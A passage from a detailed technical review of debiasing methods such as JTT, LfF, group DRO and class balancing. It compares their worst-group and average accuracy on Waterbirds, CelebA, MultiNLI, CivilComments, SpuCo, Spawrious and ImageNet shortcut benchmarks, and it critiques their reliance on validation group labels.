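Liu and colleagues compared JTT with four other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut is to predict contradiction from negation words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether it mentions a demographic group, such as Muslims or women. Each cell in the table gives the worst-group accuracy, with the average accuracy in brackets.

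| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 77.2% (85.1%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 70.2% (80.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

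JTT had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods that train without group labels. On average, it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. LfF closed 29% of the gap on Waterbirds and 72% on CelebA.

Average accuracy fell most on CelebA, where JTT scored 7.6 points lower than ordinary training and LfF 10.5 points lower. Out of 1,000 faces in the usual proportions, ordinary training misclassifies about 44 and JTT about 120. Eight or nine of the 1,000 are blond men. JTT makes three or four fewer mistakes on them than ordinary training does, but about 80 more on everyone else. Group DRO makes fewer mistakes on blond men than JTT and misclassifies about 71 faces in total.

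### What the error set contained

JTT can help a group only if some of its images are in the error set. Liu and colleagues checked this with the training group labels, which JTT doesn't use. They measured recall, the share of the worst group that is in the error set, and precision, the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group. Enrichment is precision divided by the group's share of the training data.

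| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 15.9 |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 8.6 |

The weak enrichment on MultiNLI follows largely from the size of the error set. With *n_g* examples in the group, *n* in the training data and |*E*| in the error set:

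$$\text{enrichment}=\frac{\text{precision}}{n_g/n}=\frac{\text{recall}}{|E|/n}\le\frac{n}{|E|}$$

The second step holds because precision is recall times *n_g*/|*E*|. Since recall can't exceed 1, a large error set limits the enrichment of every group. On MultiNLI, recall and precision together imply an error set of about 60,000 of the 206,000 training pairs, so no group's enrichment could exceed 3.4. The identification model got roughly 30% of the training data wrong on MultiNLI, compared with about 5% on Waterbirds and 9% on CelebA. Most of its MultiNLI errors were ordinary mistakes on a harder, three-class task. JTT's gain over ordinary training was also smallest on MultiNLI.

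Even on the image datasets, most examples in the error set did not contradict the shortcut. The table below combines Liu and colleagues' enrichment figures for each group with the group sizes and the values of λ they used. The last column gives each group's share of the final model's training data after JTT repeats the error set.

| Dataset | Group | Enrichment | Images in error set (approx.) | Share before | Share after |
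|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 15.92 | 49 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 6.97 | 69 | 3.8% | 23% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 2.40 | 136 | 22.0% | 48% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 0.02 | 4 | 73.0% | 13% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 10.44 | 1,300 | 0.9% | 8% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 5.42 | 10,600 | 14.1% | 65% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 0.32 | 1,800 | 41.1% | 19% |
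| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 0.01 | 60 | 44.0% | 9% |

More than half of the Waterbirds error set shows waterbirds on water, and about three quarters of the CelebA error set shows blond women. These images are bias-aligned but belong to the rarer class, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the identification model gets them wrong. JTT therefore reverses the class balance. Blond people make up 15% of the original CelebA training data but about 72% of the data used to train the final model. This shift may explain much of the loss in average accuracy.

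The extra images of the rarer class matter. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, it was 86.0%. So the mix of groups seems to matter far more than which images represent them. They also used the true group labels to up-weight only the bias-conflicting groups, which gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, both well below JTT. However, this approach treated the two bias-conflicting groups alike instead of balancing all four groups.

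On CivilComments, JTT did little more than up-weight the rarer class. Its error set was about 11% of the training data, which is also the share of toxic comments. All eight groups of toxic comments had an enrichment of about 8.5, while every group of non-toxic comments was below 0.1. The identification model had apparently classified nearly everything as non-toxic. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

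### Group labels in the validation set

Liu and colleagues' main results depend on choosing settings with a group-labelled validation set. When they instead chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, the gains disappeared.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
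| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All the scores tuned for average accuracy are below ordinary training's 72.6% and 47.2%, but that comparison is unfair because Liu and colleagues tuned ordinary training for worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' standard runs of ordinary training, which scored 60.0% and 41.1%, are a fairer comparison. JTT roughly matches them, while LfF falls about 16 points short on each dataset.

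Tuning these methods for average accuracy leads to the wrong settings. Liu and colleagues found that it typically resulted in longer training and weaker penalties on large parameters. Networks then fit every training image, so there is little loss left to up-weight.

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) tested LfF with seven values of *q*, the parameter of GCE. Average validation accuracy selected the lowest value, 0.05, on five of six datasets and 0.1 on the other. The values that worked best on test data were much higher: 0.75 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and 0.95 on BAR. At 0.05, GCE is almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy, and LfF hardly works with ordinary cross-entropy.

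They also propose a measure of this loss, the price of unawareness. It is the worst-group accuracy of the best available settings divided by that of the settings with the best average validation accuracy:

$$\text{price of unawareness}=\frac{\max_{\gamma}\text{WGA}(\gamma)}{\text{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{avg}})}$$

We can measure how much group labels help in choosing settings by dividing the highest worst-group test accuracy that any settings reach by the worst-group test accuracy of the settings that average validation accuracy selects. A ratio of 1 means the labels wouldn't have helped. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, the ratio on Waterbirds is about 1.8 for LfF and 1.4 for JTT, and on CelebA it is about 3.2 for LfF and 2.0 for JTT. These are slight underestimates if tuning for the worst group missed the best settings.

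A validation set with group labels is therefore a hidden form of supervision, even though its images never enter the training loss. Its labels determine *T*, λ, the learning rate, the penalty and when training stops. On CelebA, this means training many classifiers and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on its worst group, usually blond men. LfF and JTT reduce the number of group labels needed, but someone still has to identify the shortcut.

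The original LfF experiments are harder to judge in this respect. Nam and colleagues did not tune *q*, but *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that the LfF paper doesn't specify how they chose their other settings or the version of the model to test.

Group information can leak even into average validation accuracy. The standard Waterbirds validation set, like the test set, splits each bird type evenly between land and water, so an unweighted average gives the rare groups more weight than they have in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the groups to their training proportions.

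The labelled validation set can be quite small. The standard one has about 1,200 images for Waterbirds and 19,900 for CelebA. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT with smaller and smaller parts of it:

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

With 119 labelled images, JTT did as well on Waterbirds as with the full set. With about 60, it lost more than ten points but still did better than ordinary training. On CelebA, 993 images were enough, although only about nine of them would show blond men if the sample had the usual proportions, and each would shift the measured accuracy for blond men by 11 points. Tuning on so few images can rule out very bad settings but can hardly separate good ones, and apparently ruling out the bad ones was enough. Datasets with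 more groups need more labels to cover them all.

### Simple balancing

If JTT works partly by up-weighting the rarer class, balancing the classes directly should do about as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on the same four datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). Class reweighting draws examples from each class equally often during training. Class subsampling discards examples from the larger classes until all classes are the same size. Neither requires group labels in training, but the versions that balance groups instead of classes do.

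Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. For the first three columns of results in the table, they chose the settings using a validation set with group labels. The last column shows the average over the four datasets when they chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of four datasets | Average without validation group labels |
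|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

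In the later study, JTT no longer has a large lead over ordinary training. Its results are close to the original ones on Waterbirds and somewhat lower on CelebA, but ordinary training does far better than it did originally, with 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.2%, probably because it was tuned more thoroughly. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty on CelebA, all with the same batch size. They did not try the pair that worked best for ordinary training in the later study, a learning rate of 0.0001 with a penalty of 0.1. The original comparison therefore understated what ordinary training can do with the help of a labelled validation set.

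JTT scores four points below ordinary training on CelebA, but its standard deviation is 7.7 points, so this isn't good evidence that JTT does harm there. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the methods that train without group labels, except that class subsampling did worse on CivilComments. But class reweighting has two fewer settings to tune than JTT and takes about half as long to train per epoch. Without validation group labels, JTT scores an average of 3.5 points below ordinary training and almost nine below class reweighting.

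Because the smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images, group subsampling trains on only 224 of the 4,795 images, yet it has the highest score in the column. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data. The networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which probably helps explain why so few images are enough.

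Balancing was less effective than group DRO on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0% and no balancing method got above 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing suits cases where the shortcut covers most of the data. Only about 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs contain one of the negation words, so balancing discards or neglects much useful data to remove a fairly minor shortcut.

### Milder bias

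In the LfF paper's tests on digits and objects, at least 95% of the training images were bias-aligned. Lee and colleagues tested ordinary training, LfF and seven other methods, not including JTT, on data with 0.5% to 20% bias-conflicting images. They used Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, versions of BAR with some bias-conflicting training images, and BFFHQ, a set of faces in which the task is to recognise age and the shortcut is gender. They chose settings by the harmonic mean of the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting validation images, so LfF's settings again depended on validation labels. The table shows selected results, averaged over five runs.

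| Dataset | Bias-conflicting training images | ERM, unbiased | LfF, unbiased | ERM, bias-conflicting only | LfF, bias-conflicting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 49.9% | 76.2% | 44.1% | 74.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 79.5% | 85.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 78.1% | 73.4% | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 89.4% | 78.6% | 80.3% | 69.4% |
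| BFFHQ | 20% | 95.5% | 83.6% | 92.9% | 81.4% |
| Waterbirds | 1% | 64.3% | 61.7% | 37.9% | 62.2% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 73.2% | 65.8% | 55.9% | 67.8% |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| BAR | 1% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| BAR | 5% | 90.9% | 90.7% | 82.7% | 82.4% |
| BAR | 20% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 90.5% | 91.8% |

On Colored MNIST, LfF's 26-point lead shrinks as the bias gets milder, and with 20% bias-conflicting images it trails by two points. On BFFHQ with 5% or 20% bias-conflicting images, it scores about 11 or 12 points below ordinary training, even on the images it is meant to help. These datasets are still biased at 20%, since ordinary training remains 5 to 20 points less accurate on bias-conflicting images than on bias-aligned ones.

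On Waterbirds, LfF raises accuracy on bias-conflicting images at every level in the table, but greatly lowers it on bias-aligned images. Judging from the figures, with 5% bias-conflicting images, accuracy on bias-aligned images appears to have fallen from 90.6% to 63.9%. These networks started from random parameters instead of ImageNet features, so the Waterbirds scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables.

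The BFFHQ result seems to come from a biased model that isn't biased enough. With 1% bias-conflicting images, LfF's biased model, a ResNet-18, got 74% of the bias-conflicting validation images right, so it had learned a good deal about age as well as gender. When Lee and colleagues replaced the ResNet-18 with a much smaller network, that share fell to 57%, and the debiased model's unbiased accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.5%, slightly above ordinary training. The biased model can learn more about the target when there are more bias-conflicting training images, which would explain why LfF falls further behind as the bias gets milder.

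*Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) also varied the strength of the bias and found that LfF's performance rose and then fell as the bias became extreme. In its tests on unbiased training data, existing methods that rely on a deliberately biased model severely reduced accuracy. This is a risk for anyone using LfF as a precaution on data that may not be biased.

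## What happens when there are four classes and more groups?

On the two main test datasets with four classes, JTT beats ordinary training by a wide margin but falls well short of methods that use group labels. On a third dataset, Spawrious, one preprint reports slightly lower worst-group scores for JTT than for ordinary training. None of these studies tested LfF.

### SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun

Joshi and colleagues built the first two datasets. SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet photographs in four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water, while small dogs are usually indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,000 training images in its usual setting and 500 in the other, for a total of 42,000 images in eight groups.

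Grass is the most common background for both landbirds on land and big dogs outdoors, so a network that recognises grass still has to tell birds from dogs. The division of dogs by size is also rough, with the pug and the Affenpinscher counted as big and the Ibizan hound as small. Some of an identification model's mistakes will therefore reflect odd labels rather than the background.

In SpuCoSun, the class is the type of place in the background, and the shortcut is the object in front of it. The four classes are recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure, and the photographs come from the scene collection SUN397. Joshi and colleagues generated pictures of objects with a text-to-image model, cut them out and pasted one into the middle of each photograph. Recreational places usually appear with sports equipment, residential ones with fruit or vegetables, cultural ones with baked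 goods, and infrastructure with containers such as cans and barrels.

Every type of place occurs with every type of object, which gives 16 groups. The usual object appears in 98.5% of a class's training images, and each of the other three types in 0.5%. If the training set has 28,092 images in total, as the paper's summary of the datasets indicates, each rare group has about 35. The paper's text gives 28,092 as the number per class, which would mean about 140. (A second version of SpuCoSun uses objects that networks learn faster. All SpuCoSun scores below are for the slower version.)

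### JTT against seven other methods

Joshi and colleagues compared eight methods with ordinary training on these two datasets, as well as on Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars, which has two classes and eight groups. They trained more than 5,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the three with the best worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set, and ran each chosen combination three times.

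The methods differ in how they use group labels:

- JTT, SPARE and EIIL use them only for choosing settings. SPARE sorts the images of each class into clusters by an early model's outputs. EIIL looks for the division of the training data to which a first model is most sensitive.
- SSA and DFR also train on the group-labelled validation images. SSA learns to predict group labels for the training set, and DFR is a form of last-layer retraining.
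- Group balancing, group DRO and PDE need a group label for every training image. PDE starts with a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

| Method | SpuCoAnimals, worst group | SpuCoAnimals, average | SpuCoSun, worst group | SpuCoSun, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.0% | 75.8% | 29.3% | 96.0% |
| JTT | 57.4% | 83.6% | 55.8% | 88.8% |
| SPARE | 61.6% | 76.5% | 62.2% | 80.3% |
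| EIIL | 64.9% | 77.3% | 65.9% | 76.1% |
| SSA | 64.4% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 83.9% |
| DFR | 66.5% | 80.0% | 67.3% | 79.9% |
| Group balancing | 69.9% | 79.1% | 69.9% | 79.1% |
| Group DRO | 67.1% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| PDE | 70.1% | 78.7% | 67.6% | 77.7% |

JTT raises worst-group accuracy by 18 points on SpuCoAnimals and by 27 on SpuCoSun, but it still has the lowest worst-group accuracy of the eight methods on both datasets, 13 or 14 points below the best. Even SPARE and EIIL, which need no more group labels than JTT, score 4 to 10 points higher.

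JTT's gain over ERM is much larger on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun than on the simple benchmarks. In the same study, it gained only 3.0 points on Waterbirds and 2.8 on CelebA, where well-tuned ERM was already close to 80%. On SpuCoAnimals, JTT closed about 60% of the gap between ERM and the best method that uses training group labels. The figure was about 65% on SpuCoSun, 29% on Waterbirds and 23% on CelebA.

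On the small benchmarks, JTT's error set consisted largely of images from the rarer class, so its gains there may have come partly from correcting the imbalance between classes. That can't explain its gains on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, where all four classes are the same size.

On SpuCoAnimals, JTT even raised average accuracy by eight points over ERM. One likely reason is that Joshi and colleagues chose ERM's settings by worst-group accuracy, as they did for the other methods. JTT also repeats the examples in its error set, which makes each epoch much longer and would help if the ERM classifier hadn't finished learning.

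JTT might have done better with a different λ. Its final λ was 100 on both datasets, and the search ranges Joshi and colleagues list for SpuCoAnimals include no other value. The usual settings in SpuCoAnimals outnumber the unusual ones by only 20 to 1, so a λ of 20 would balance them if the error set were perfect.

On both new datasets, Joshi and colleagues trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50, keeping the features it had learned through CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with captions. They avoided ImageNet pretraining because it might already have included the SpuCoAnimals photographs. The results therefore show how well each method reweights fixed features, but not whether JTT would help a whole network learn better features from these images.

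### More groups

Joshi and colleagues report that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows almost linearly with the number of groups, averaging at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight, and 18 with sixteen. The gaps in the next table come from their published scores for the eight methods, without ERM.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | JTT's gap | Mean gap of the eight methods |
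|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 26.2 | 13.0 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 33.0 | 15.1 |

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy grows, but most of the increase comes between four and eight groups, and going from eight to sixteen adds only about two points. JTT's gap grows faster and is the largest of the eight methods on the last three datasets. This is partly because JTT has the highest average accuracy of the eight on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, so its wide gap doesn't only reflect poor worst-group accuracy.

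Some widening is inevitable, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If a classifier were truly 75% accurate on every group, each measured accuracy would have this standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{250}}\approx 2.7\ \text{percentage points}$$

The lowest of 16 independent measurements is, on average, about 1.77 standard errors below the true value. A classifier that was equally accurate on every group would therefore still have a gap of almost five points. With four groups of the same size, the gap would be just under three. The smallest gap any method achieved on SpuCoSun was 9.2 points, so chance could account for about half of it.

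Joshi and colleagues attribute the trend mainly to tuning. With more groups, more of them have low accuracy, and settings that help one neglected group may not help another. They also found that group DRO gave very different weights to rare groups within the same SpuCoSun class, even though those groups are the same size. They suspect that this makes the network overfit to one of those groups. That can't happen on Waterbirds because each class has only one rare group.

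The validation set adds to the problem because, by the paper's group counts, each rare group in SpuCoAnimals has only 25 validation images. A single image changes a group's measured accuracy by four percentage points, so choosing settings by the lowest accuracy among four such groups depends partly on chance.

Across the datasets, the worst settings in the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings, and the gap was larger on datasets with more groups or classes. According to Joshi and colleagues, tuning also takes about 100 times as much computation for JTT, SPARE and EIIL as for the other methods, because each combination of settings requires inferring the groups and then training a final model.

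They suggest a way to tune the first step with less computation. For JTT, this means running the identification model on the validation images and checking how well its mistakes match the rare groups, without training a final model. This measure correlated strongly with final worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. The method still needs a validation set with group labels.

### More classes

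Joshi and colleagues describe a second trend: raising worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy more when there are more classes. They compare UrbanCars with SpuCoAnimals because both have eight groups. They report that the methods' worst-group and average accuracies were nearly unrelated on UrbanCars but had a strong negative correlation on SpuCoAnimals.

Their explanation is that the final model learns the classes largely from the images the methods up-weight, and a harder task with more classes requires typical examples. If many of the up-weighted images are outliers, the model learns features that don't carry over to new images, and average accuracy falls. This is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test it directly.

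The published scores also support the trend less clearly than the paper's description suggests. Across the eight methods' mean scores on SpuCoAnimals, the correlation between average and worst-group accuracy is only about −0.4, and without JTT it rises to about 0.5. On SpuCoSun, leaving out JTT changes it from −0.65 to 0.2. The negative relationship in the mean scores therefore depends on JTT, which has an unusually high average and an unusually low worst-group accuracy, though Joshi and colleagues may have calculated their correlations from individual runs. Six of the eight methods also have a higher average than ordinary training (ERM) on SpuCoAnimals, so the methods did not generally reduce average accuracy there.

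On SpuCoSun, every method lost average accuracy, from 7 points for JTT to 20 for EIIL. But most of that loss may come from how the images were made, because the pasted object covers part of the scene. To measure this effect, Joshi and colleagues blanked out the central quarter of every image and trained a network on the rest. It reached only 76.8% accuracy, and 71.3% on its worst group. ERM can therefore average 96.0% only because the object indicates the correct class in nearly every image. A classifier that ignored the object would score close to 77%, and the methods that use training group labels average 78% to 79%.

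The same test suggests that group balancing, with 69.9% on the worst group, was already close to the limit for these features. The limit isn't fixed, however. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, PDE's worst-group accuracy on SpuCoSun rose from 67.6% to 89.2% and its average from 77.7% to 94.0%. Its gap fell from 10 points to 5, with the same 16 groups and four classes. (Joshi and colleagues report no transformer result for JTT.)

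They acknowledge that a controlled experiment on the number of groups and classes is "fundamentally impossible", because changing either also changes other properties of the data, such as how fast a network learns the shortcut. In their benchmark, the pretrained features changed as well.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, give another reason for caution. They measure how much of a dataset's difficulty is due to the shortcut by comparing an ERM model with one that gives rare groups more weight:

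$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst test group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst test group}\mid\text{ERM model})}$$

A high *K* means that the reweighted model does much better on the worst group. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but only 0.22 for a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, although all three have two classes and four groups. The ranking of methods also differs between benchmarks, and Bell and colleagues found only a mild correlation between results on Waterbirds and CelebA. We therefore can't tell much from the number of classes and groups about how hard a dataset is or which method will do best on it.

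### Spawrious

The Spawrious dataset is further evidence of this. It has four classes, like SpuCoAnimals, but differs in which combinations of class and background appear in training. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six locations. The dataset has one-to-one and many-to-many splits, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. The table shows the hard versions.

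| Breed | One-to-one, training | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle, some beach | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain, some beach | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow, some beach | Desert | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert, some beach | Jungle | Desert, mountain | Beach, snow |

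In the one-to-one split, each breed has its own location in training. The training data have two parts, and the dog is on a beach in 3% of the images in one part and 13% in the other. All four breeds appear on the beach equally often, so the beach doesn't help identify the breed. In the test images, every dog appears in a location that was paired with a different breed in training.

The many-to-many split links pairs of breeds to pairs of locations. Snow narrows the answer to bulldog or dachshund, and the network has to use the dog's appearance to decide between them. At test time, the two pairs of breeds swap locations.

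No test combination of breed and location occurs in training, so JTT can't up-weight the groups it is tested on. In the one-to-one split it can still up-weight the beach images, which should push the network towards relying on the dog. The many-to-many split has no such images, because every training image fits the link between breeds and locations.

Lynch and colleagues tested six methods, including ERM and group DRO but not LfF or JTT. With a ResNet-50, ERM's average accuracy was 71.3% on the hard one-to-one split and 58.7% on the hard many-to-many split. The best methods reached 80.4% and 68.9%.

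The JTT results come from *Peel, Don't Whack*, a preprint by Alavi (2026) that used the two hard splits. The worst group is the combination of breed and location with the lowest test accuracy. The scores are means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | One-to-one, worst group | One-to-one, average | Many-to-many, worst group | Many-to-many, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.1 ± 4.1% | 79.6% | 34.1 ± 2.3% | 61.3% |
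| JTT | 53.7 ± 4.5% | 79.7% | 26.6 ± 4.9% | 63.5% |
| EIIL | 50.5 ± 5.4% | 78.8% | 29.9 ± 4.5% | 61.7% |
| SPARE | 49.7 ± 8.0% | 79.1% | 24.3 ± 5.8% | 58.5% |
| DFR | 71.9 ± 1.2% | 87.6% | 44.1 ± 1.9% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.1 ± 3.6% | 89.3% | 40.2 ± 1.3% | 65.5% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy is lower than that of ordinary training (ERM) on both splits, but the evidence that JTT does harm is weak. The 1.4-point difference on the one-to-one split is well within the variation between runs. The 7.5-point difference on the many-to-many split is about 2.4 standard errors, which is only suggestive with three runs per method. JTT's average accuracy on that split is two points higher than ERM's.

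Group DRO's 80.1% on the one-to-one split shows that the training data contained enough information to do much better. Group DRO had labels for breed and location, so it could concentrate on the beach images. JTT apparently didn't find those images or didn't up-weight them usefully. Alavi's method, which changes the backgrounds with generated edits, reached 46.5% on the worst many-to-many group, the study's highest worst-group score on that split. That fits the idea that the many-to-many split needs new combinations of breed and location more than new weights on existing ones.

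Alavi's set-up also put JTT at a disadvantage. Alavi used the same optimiser settings for every method on a given dataset and did not tune any method's own settings. JTT's identification model was always the ERM model after one epoch, and λ was 100 on Spawrious. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, tuned every method they compared.

The rule for choosing each model's final version favoured JTT. ERM, EIIL and SPARE had to use the last epoch, while Alavi chose JTT's epoch by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. This choice could help little on Spawrious, though, because the validation images came from the training distribution and included none of the test combinations.

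The CelebA results in the same preprint suggest that the fixed settings suited JTT badly. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 81.1% in the original paper, while ERM's was 44.8%, close to the original 47.2%. JTT also classified only 61.6% of blond women correctly, compared with 85.3% for ERM, even though blond women made up most of the images that JTT up-weighted in the original study. Group DRO and DFR both reached almost 90% on the worst group under the same optimiser settings, so the problem was specific to JTT.

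Better tuning might therefore help JTT match or beat ERM on Spawrious, but the many-to-many split would remain difficult even with thorough tuning. Alavi found that a fully trained ERM model made at most five mistakes per breed on held-out images that resembled the training data, so such a validation set can hardly distinguish a classifier that recognises the dog from one that relies on the location.

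## What happens on image datasets with dozens to a thousand classes?

On image datasets with many classes, JTT has mostly scored about the same as ordinary training (ERM), and LfF has scored the same or lower. This evidence is limited. The test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes retrained only one layer of the network. Most of the other datasets have no group labels, so researchers had to measure something other than worst-group accuracy.

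### ImageNet with only the last layer trained

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, compared ERM, LfF, JTT and several other methods on the full ImageNet. Because ImageNet has no shortcut labels, they tested each classifier on altered images and measured how much its accuracy changed:

- **Background:** ImageNet-9 sorts objects into nine broad classes. One version puts each object on a background from another image of the same class, and a second version uses a background from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first to the second measures reliance on backgrounds.
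- **Texture:** Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of paintings, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures. ImageNet-R has artworks and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- **Watermark:** ImageNet-W, which Li and colleagues made themselves, has a transparent watermark across every image.

The watermark test is based on an accidental pattern in ImageNet. Many training images in the "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle that names a carton factory or a contact person there. No carton image in the validation set has one, and a ResNet-50 gets only 48% of them right, compared with 76% over all classes. To make ImageNet-W, Li and colleagues printed the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeatedly across the centre of every validation image. A network that uses the watermark should do better on cartons and worse on the other classes.

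The watermark raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 points, but its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so the overall drop probably reflects both the shortcut and other damage from the watermark, such as hiding part of the object. One version of CLIP also lost 4.4 points of accuracy, although its carton probability hardly changed.

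The table gives the results for ERM, LfF, JTT and two methods that use knowledge of the shortcuts. Watermark augmentation adds watermarks to random training images. Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' method, trains several final layers on differently altered images and combines their predictions. All columns except the first show changes in percentage points, and values closer to zero are better.

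| Method | Standard accuracy | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.39% | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −56.22 | −5.19 |
| LfF | 76.35% | −26.19 | +36 | −69.34 | −56.02 | −5.61 |
| JTT | 76.33% | −26.40 | +32 | −69.48 | −56.30 | −5.55 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.32% | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −56.22 | −5.34 |
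| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.25% | −6.18 | +10 | −61.00 | −54.89 | −3.82 |

JTT is slightly worse than ERM on all five tests, and LfF on three. Most of these differences are too small to support the conclusion Li and colleagues draw from them, that the methods make networks rely more on some shortcuts. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the differences on cartons amount to one image for JTT and three for LfF. On the background test, the differences are about 15 and 17 images out of 4,050. Every method except the two that deliberately varied backgrounds during training did worse than ERM on that test, so the small drops for JTT and LfF may have nothing to do with how they choose images.

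The overall watermark results are firmer. LfF lost 0.8 points more than ERM and JTT lost 1.0 points more, or roughly 400 and 500 of the 50,000 images. Random selection of test images is unlikely to explain these gaps. Variation between training runs might, and it can't be ruled out because the results include only one figure per method. Either way, neither method reduced reliance on the watermark.

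Li and colleagues kept the features of a ResNet-50 fixed and trained only its last layer, which has about 2 million of the network's 26 million parameters, so they did not test LfF or JTT as originally designed. As in Joshi and colleagues' tests on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, the results show only how well each method reweights existing features.

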